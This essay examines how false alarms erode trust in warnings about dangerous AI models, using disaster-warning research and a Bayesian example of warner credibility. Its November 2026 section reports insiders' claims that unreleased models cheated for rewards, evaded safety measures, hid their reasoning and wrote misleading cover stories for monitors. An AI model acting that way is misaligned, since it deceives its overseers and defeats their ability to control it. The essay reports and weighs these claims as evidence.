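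Reducing false alarms from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to trust, to how closely people followed the advice or to the quality of their decisions. Stating the chance of freezing alongside the advice helped more. With the 20% trigger, it reduced the expected cost of people's decisions from about $1,050 to $991 a night, against a lowest possible cost of $920. The experiment tested a fairly narrow range of false-alarm rates, all above 50%, so it can't show how people would treat a source that was usually right.

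Other research has found little or no effect. LeClerc cites hurricane studies in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would do so again. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and matched their answers to local tornado records. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a person's county predicted whether they reported taking protective action. While 44% said they would be more critical of the next warning after a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions.

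On average, respondents estimated that 39% of their local warnings were false, when the actual figure was about 87%. It's hard to see how a ratio they misjudged so badly could influence them, but Lim and colleagues also discuss an earlier telephone survey by Trainor and colleagues (2015), which found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. People might learn from experience without being able to state a percentage. The surveys also rely on what people say they did and can't include anyone who ignored a warning and died.

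On balance, false alarms probably weaken people's response, but not everywhere and often not by much. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports one extreme case in the town of Carnation, where, after repeated false sirens, nobody joined the mayor at the evacuation site.

Researchers also disagree about whether explaining a false alarm helps. Mackie concludes that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, but Breznitz's volunteers did not. This may be because a cancelled laboratory shock feels more like a trick than a storm changing course does.

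The most relevant finding for AI may be about who gives the warning. Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* summarises Mackie's research in fire-prone parts of Australia. Warning fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season and then declined, which Mackie connected to unofficial warnings, such as media reports during the winter. Headlines about models "too dangerous to release" could similarly reduce trust in later warnings, even though the developers' own statements were more careful. Breznitz found a stronger effect when threats were similar, so nearly identical headlines in 2019 and 2026 may have led people to treat the warning about hacking as a repeat of the one about fake news.

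### How trust can fall while danger rises

Distrust of a warner is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a careful warner warns about 80% of hazardous models and 10% of safe ones, while a careless warner warns about every model. A listener at first thinks a warner is equally likely to be careful or careless, and knows that 10% of models are hazardous.

Suppose careful warners judge 1,000 models and careless warners judge another 1,000, and each group of models includes 100 hazardous ones. The careful warners warn about 80 of their hazardous models and 90 of their safe ones, while the careless warners warn about every model. Of these 1,170 warnings, 180 are about real hazards, so a first warning implies a 15% chance of a hazard.

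Now suppose that the model turns out to be safe. Careful warners gave 90 of the warnings about safe models and careless ones gave 900, so the chance that this warner is careful is 90 in 990, or 9%. If the same warner warns about another model, the chance of a hazard is:

(0.09 × 0.08 + 0.91 × 0.10) / (0.09 × 0.17 + 0.91 × 1) ≈ 11%

If 30% of the next generation of models are hazardous, the same calculation gives 31%.

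| Warning | Hazardous models | Chance beforehand that the warner is careful | Chance of a hazard after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 50% | 15% |
| Second, after the first passed | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Second, about a more dangerous generation | 30% | 9% | 31% |
| The same, from a warner known to be careful | 30% | 100% | 77% |

After earlier warnings have passed without harm, the listener trusts the warner much less than at the start, even though the danger has doubled. Someone who dismisses a new warning because the last one did not come true overlooks how the models have changed.

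But the warning added only about one percentage point to the 30%. The listener must have learned from some other source that models had become more dangerous. If the only evidence for the higher rate is the warner's word, the argument is circular. Distrust also makes the warning less informative. A warning from someone known to be careful would have raised the estimate to 77%, which might justify much stronger precautions.

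In this example, most of the loss of trust happens when the listener hears the warning. Careless warners give so many of the warnings that hearing one lowers the chance that the warner is careful from 50% to about 15%. If nothing then happens, the chance falls to 9%. But if the response to the warning would have averted any real hazard, an uneventful outcome is not evidence about the warner, and the chance should stay at about 15%.

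Between GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, developers released many language models without calling them too dangerous for the public. If careless developers warned about every model, even one such release would prove that its developer was careful. But a careless developer might warn only when it wants publicity, so past silence should restore only some of the lost trust.

### What makes a warning informative

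A warning is more informative the less likely the warner is to warn about a safe model. In the example, a careful warner is eight times as likely to warn about a hazardous model as about a safe one (80% against 10%), so their warning multiplies the odds of a hazard by eight. At a hazard rate of 30%, the odds rise from 3:7 to 24:7, which gives the 77% above. A careless warner's warning doesn't change the odds.

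Sacrifice can raise the multiplier, because people who give something up each time they warn have a reason not to warn about safe models. OpenAI gave up a flagship product the day before its developer conference when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic may have given up less by withholding Mythos Preview, since the company was short of computing power and the warning could have served as advertising. But sacrifice is evidence only of sincerity, and sincere people can still be wrong.

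A prediction is more useful if it names a harm and a date, so that people can later agree on whether it came true. Anthropic forecast in April that many other companies would match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI had done so after about five. A warning that a model "could be dangerous" can't be proved wrong, so the warner can't earn credit for it.

The road-salting experiment suggests that developers should also give probabilities. A company that puts the chance of a serious attack within a year at 20% is not wrong if no attack occurs. But after 20 such forecasts, outsiders could see whether about four had come true. Few developers have published enough forecasts for outsiders to check them this way.

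Claims about what a model can already do are easier to check than predictions of harm. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without detecting the problem. Other programmers can confirm that such a flaw exists, but its existence doesn't show that attackers will cause great damage. GPT-2 could write believable news stories, but few people seem to have used it to deceive anyone.

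Independent tests matter most when listeners distrust the warner. In the third case in the table, the chance of a hazard is 31%. If an outside laboratory's test flags 80% of hazardous models and 10% of safe ones, a flag raises that chance to about 79%. That is slightly above the 77% for a warner known to be careful, so one good test fully offsets the warner's poor reputation. This works only if the laboratory's mistakes are independent of the warner's. A tester who reruns the developer's own benchmark may repeat the developer's error.

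The main difference between the warnings about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview is that outside evidence supported the second. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, and people with no product to sell had already noticed the wider trend. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, for example, was spending hours a day on security reports written with AI.

The character of a warner can also give some early clues. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur used decades of hindsight to examine 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s about technologies such as DDT, fluoridation and contraceptive pills. He looked for signs visible from the start, including who first raised the alarm, its main supporters' biases, and how the media covered it. Some traits helped separate true warnings from false ones, but none did so with certainty.

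### The employees' warnings of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios published a warning that came from individuals rather than a company. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely.

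According to these sources, the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Reinforcement learning had made them better at cheating to get rewards, including by evading safety measures. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitors that read it. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies or stop training new ones. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable.

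The headline, which described models "too powerful to ever release", was stronger than the story. Several of the people Mills spoke to were arguing about what to do now, and those who expected a technical fix presumably did not mean "ever". If one of the companies releases a comparable model next year, readers who remember only the headline will think the employees were wrong.

The employees who gave the warning may have risked their jobs by talking to reporters about secret models. Some accused executives of being out of touch with the danger and feared that those executives would choose profit over safety. However, anonymity reduces the risk to sources' jobs and prevents readers from learning whether a source works on safety or has a grievance. Parts of the warning were hardly rebellious, since Anthropic's head of alignment had already written publicly in September that development was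 becoming too fast to keep safe.

The number of independent witnesses is also unclear. The sources were people inside and outside the two companies, and Mills does not say how many had tested the models themselves. Two dozen people who have read the same internal test results and discussed them with one another may provide little more evidence than two or three. Employees who saw no problem would also have had less reason to contact a reporter.

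Outside evidence supports some of the claims better than others. The models' power is already public knowledge, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. The proof does not show whether anyone can control the model. The break-in at Hugging Face, which also involved unreleased models, is better evidence of a control problem. In December the AI Security Institute reported that AI systems were becoming harder to monitor, which is consistent with the employees' account of hidden reasoning. The claim that some models may be impossible to contain still depends on tests inside the companies.

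The companies did not dismiss the warning. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a cost, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That reply weakens the case some people make for simply restricting frontier models to staff.

The employees' claims about control therefore deserve more weight than a company's announcement of its own product, but less than an outside test. The employees gave no date and named no model, so their warning may be impossible to check later. If the companies keep the models internal and nothing visibly goes wrong, sceptics can call the warning a false alarm and the employees can say that restraint averted the harm. Letting an outside laboratory repeat the containment tests would settle much more than waiting.

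### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can object that this way of judging warnings never counts one as wrong. If harm follows, the warning was right, and if it doesn't, the person who gave the warning can say that the precautions worked, that the harm is still coming, or that the press exaggerated. Since 2019, developers have announced models they called dangerous, and no catastrophe has followed any release.

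The objection is fair, so the excuses need stricter tests. "Averted" should count only when someone can identify what the response prevented, and "came later" only when the kind of harm in the warning occurs. All other warnings should be treated as unsettled and earn the warner no credit. By that standard, the GPT-2 warning counts as a correct forecast with bad timing, and most of the 2026 warnings earn no credit yet.

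A long run without catastrophe is evidence of safety, but it has limits. If ten comparable models cause no severe harm, the true rate of severe harm could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. After 60 such models, the limit falls to about 5%. Both figures assume that the next model is as risky as the earlier ones, which is a poor assumption if the next model can attack a company network and an earlier one could barely keep basic details consistent in its writing.

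The sceptics' best answer is that the claim that new models are more dangerous comes mostly from AI companies, which profit from seeming powerful. The result of the calculation above depends on whether the hazard rate really rose from 10% to 30%, and nobody has measured either figure. This objection is weaker for hacking, where outside testers found large increases in ability, than for claims about models that nobody outside the companies has examined.

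Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. According to Hansen and Tickner, the US response to swine flu in 1976 caused some deaths and diverted resources from other health risks. Withholding a model can deprive defenders of a useful tool, as the suspension of Mythos 5 did.

A delay can be justified even when harm is unlikely. If a release could do 50 times as much damage as delaying it would, a delay that prevents the damage is worthwhile once the chance of that damage exceeds 2%. Sceptics are right that this reasoning would justify any delay if the imagined loss were large enough, so people who issue warnings should give evidence for the size of the loss as well as its probability.
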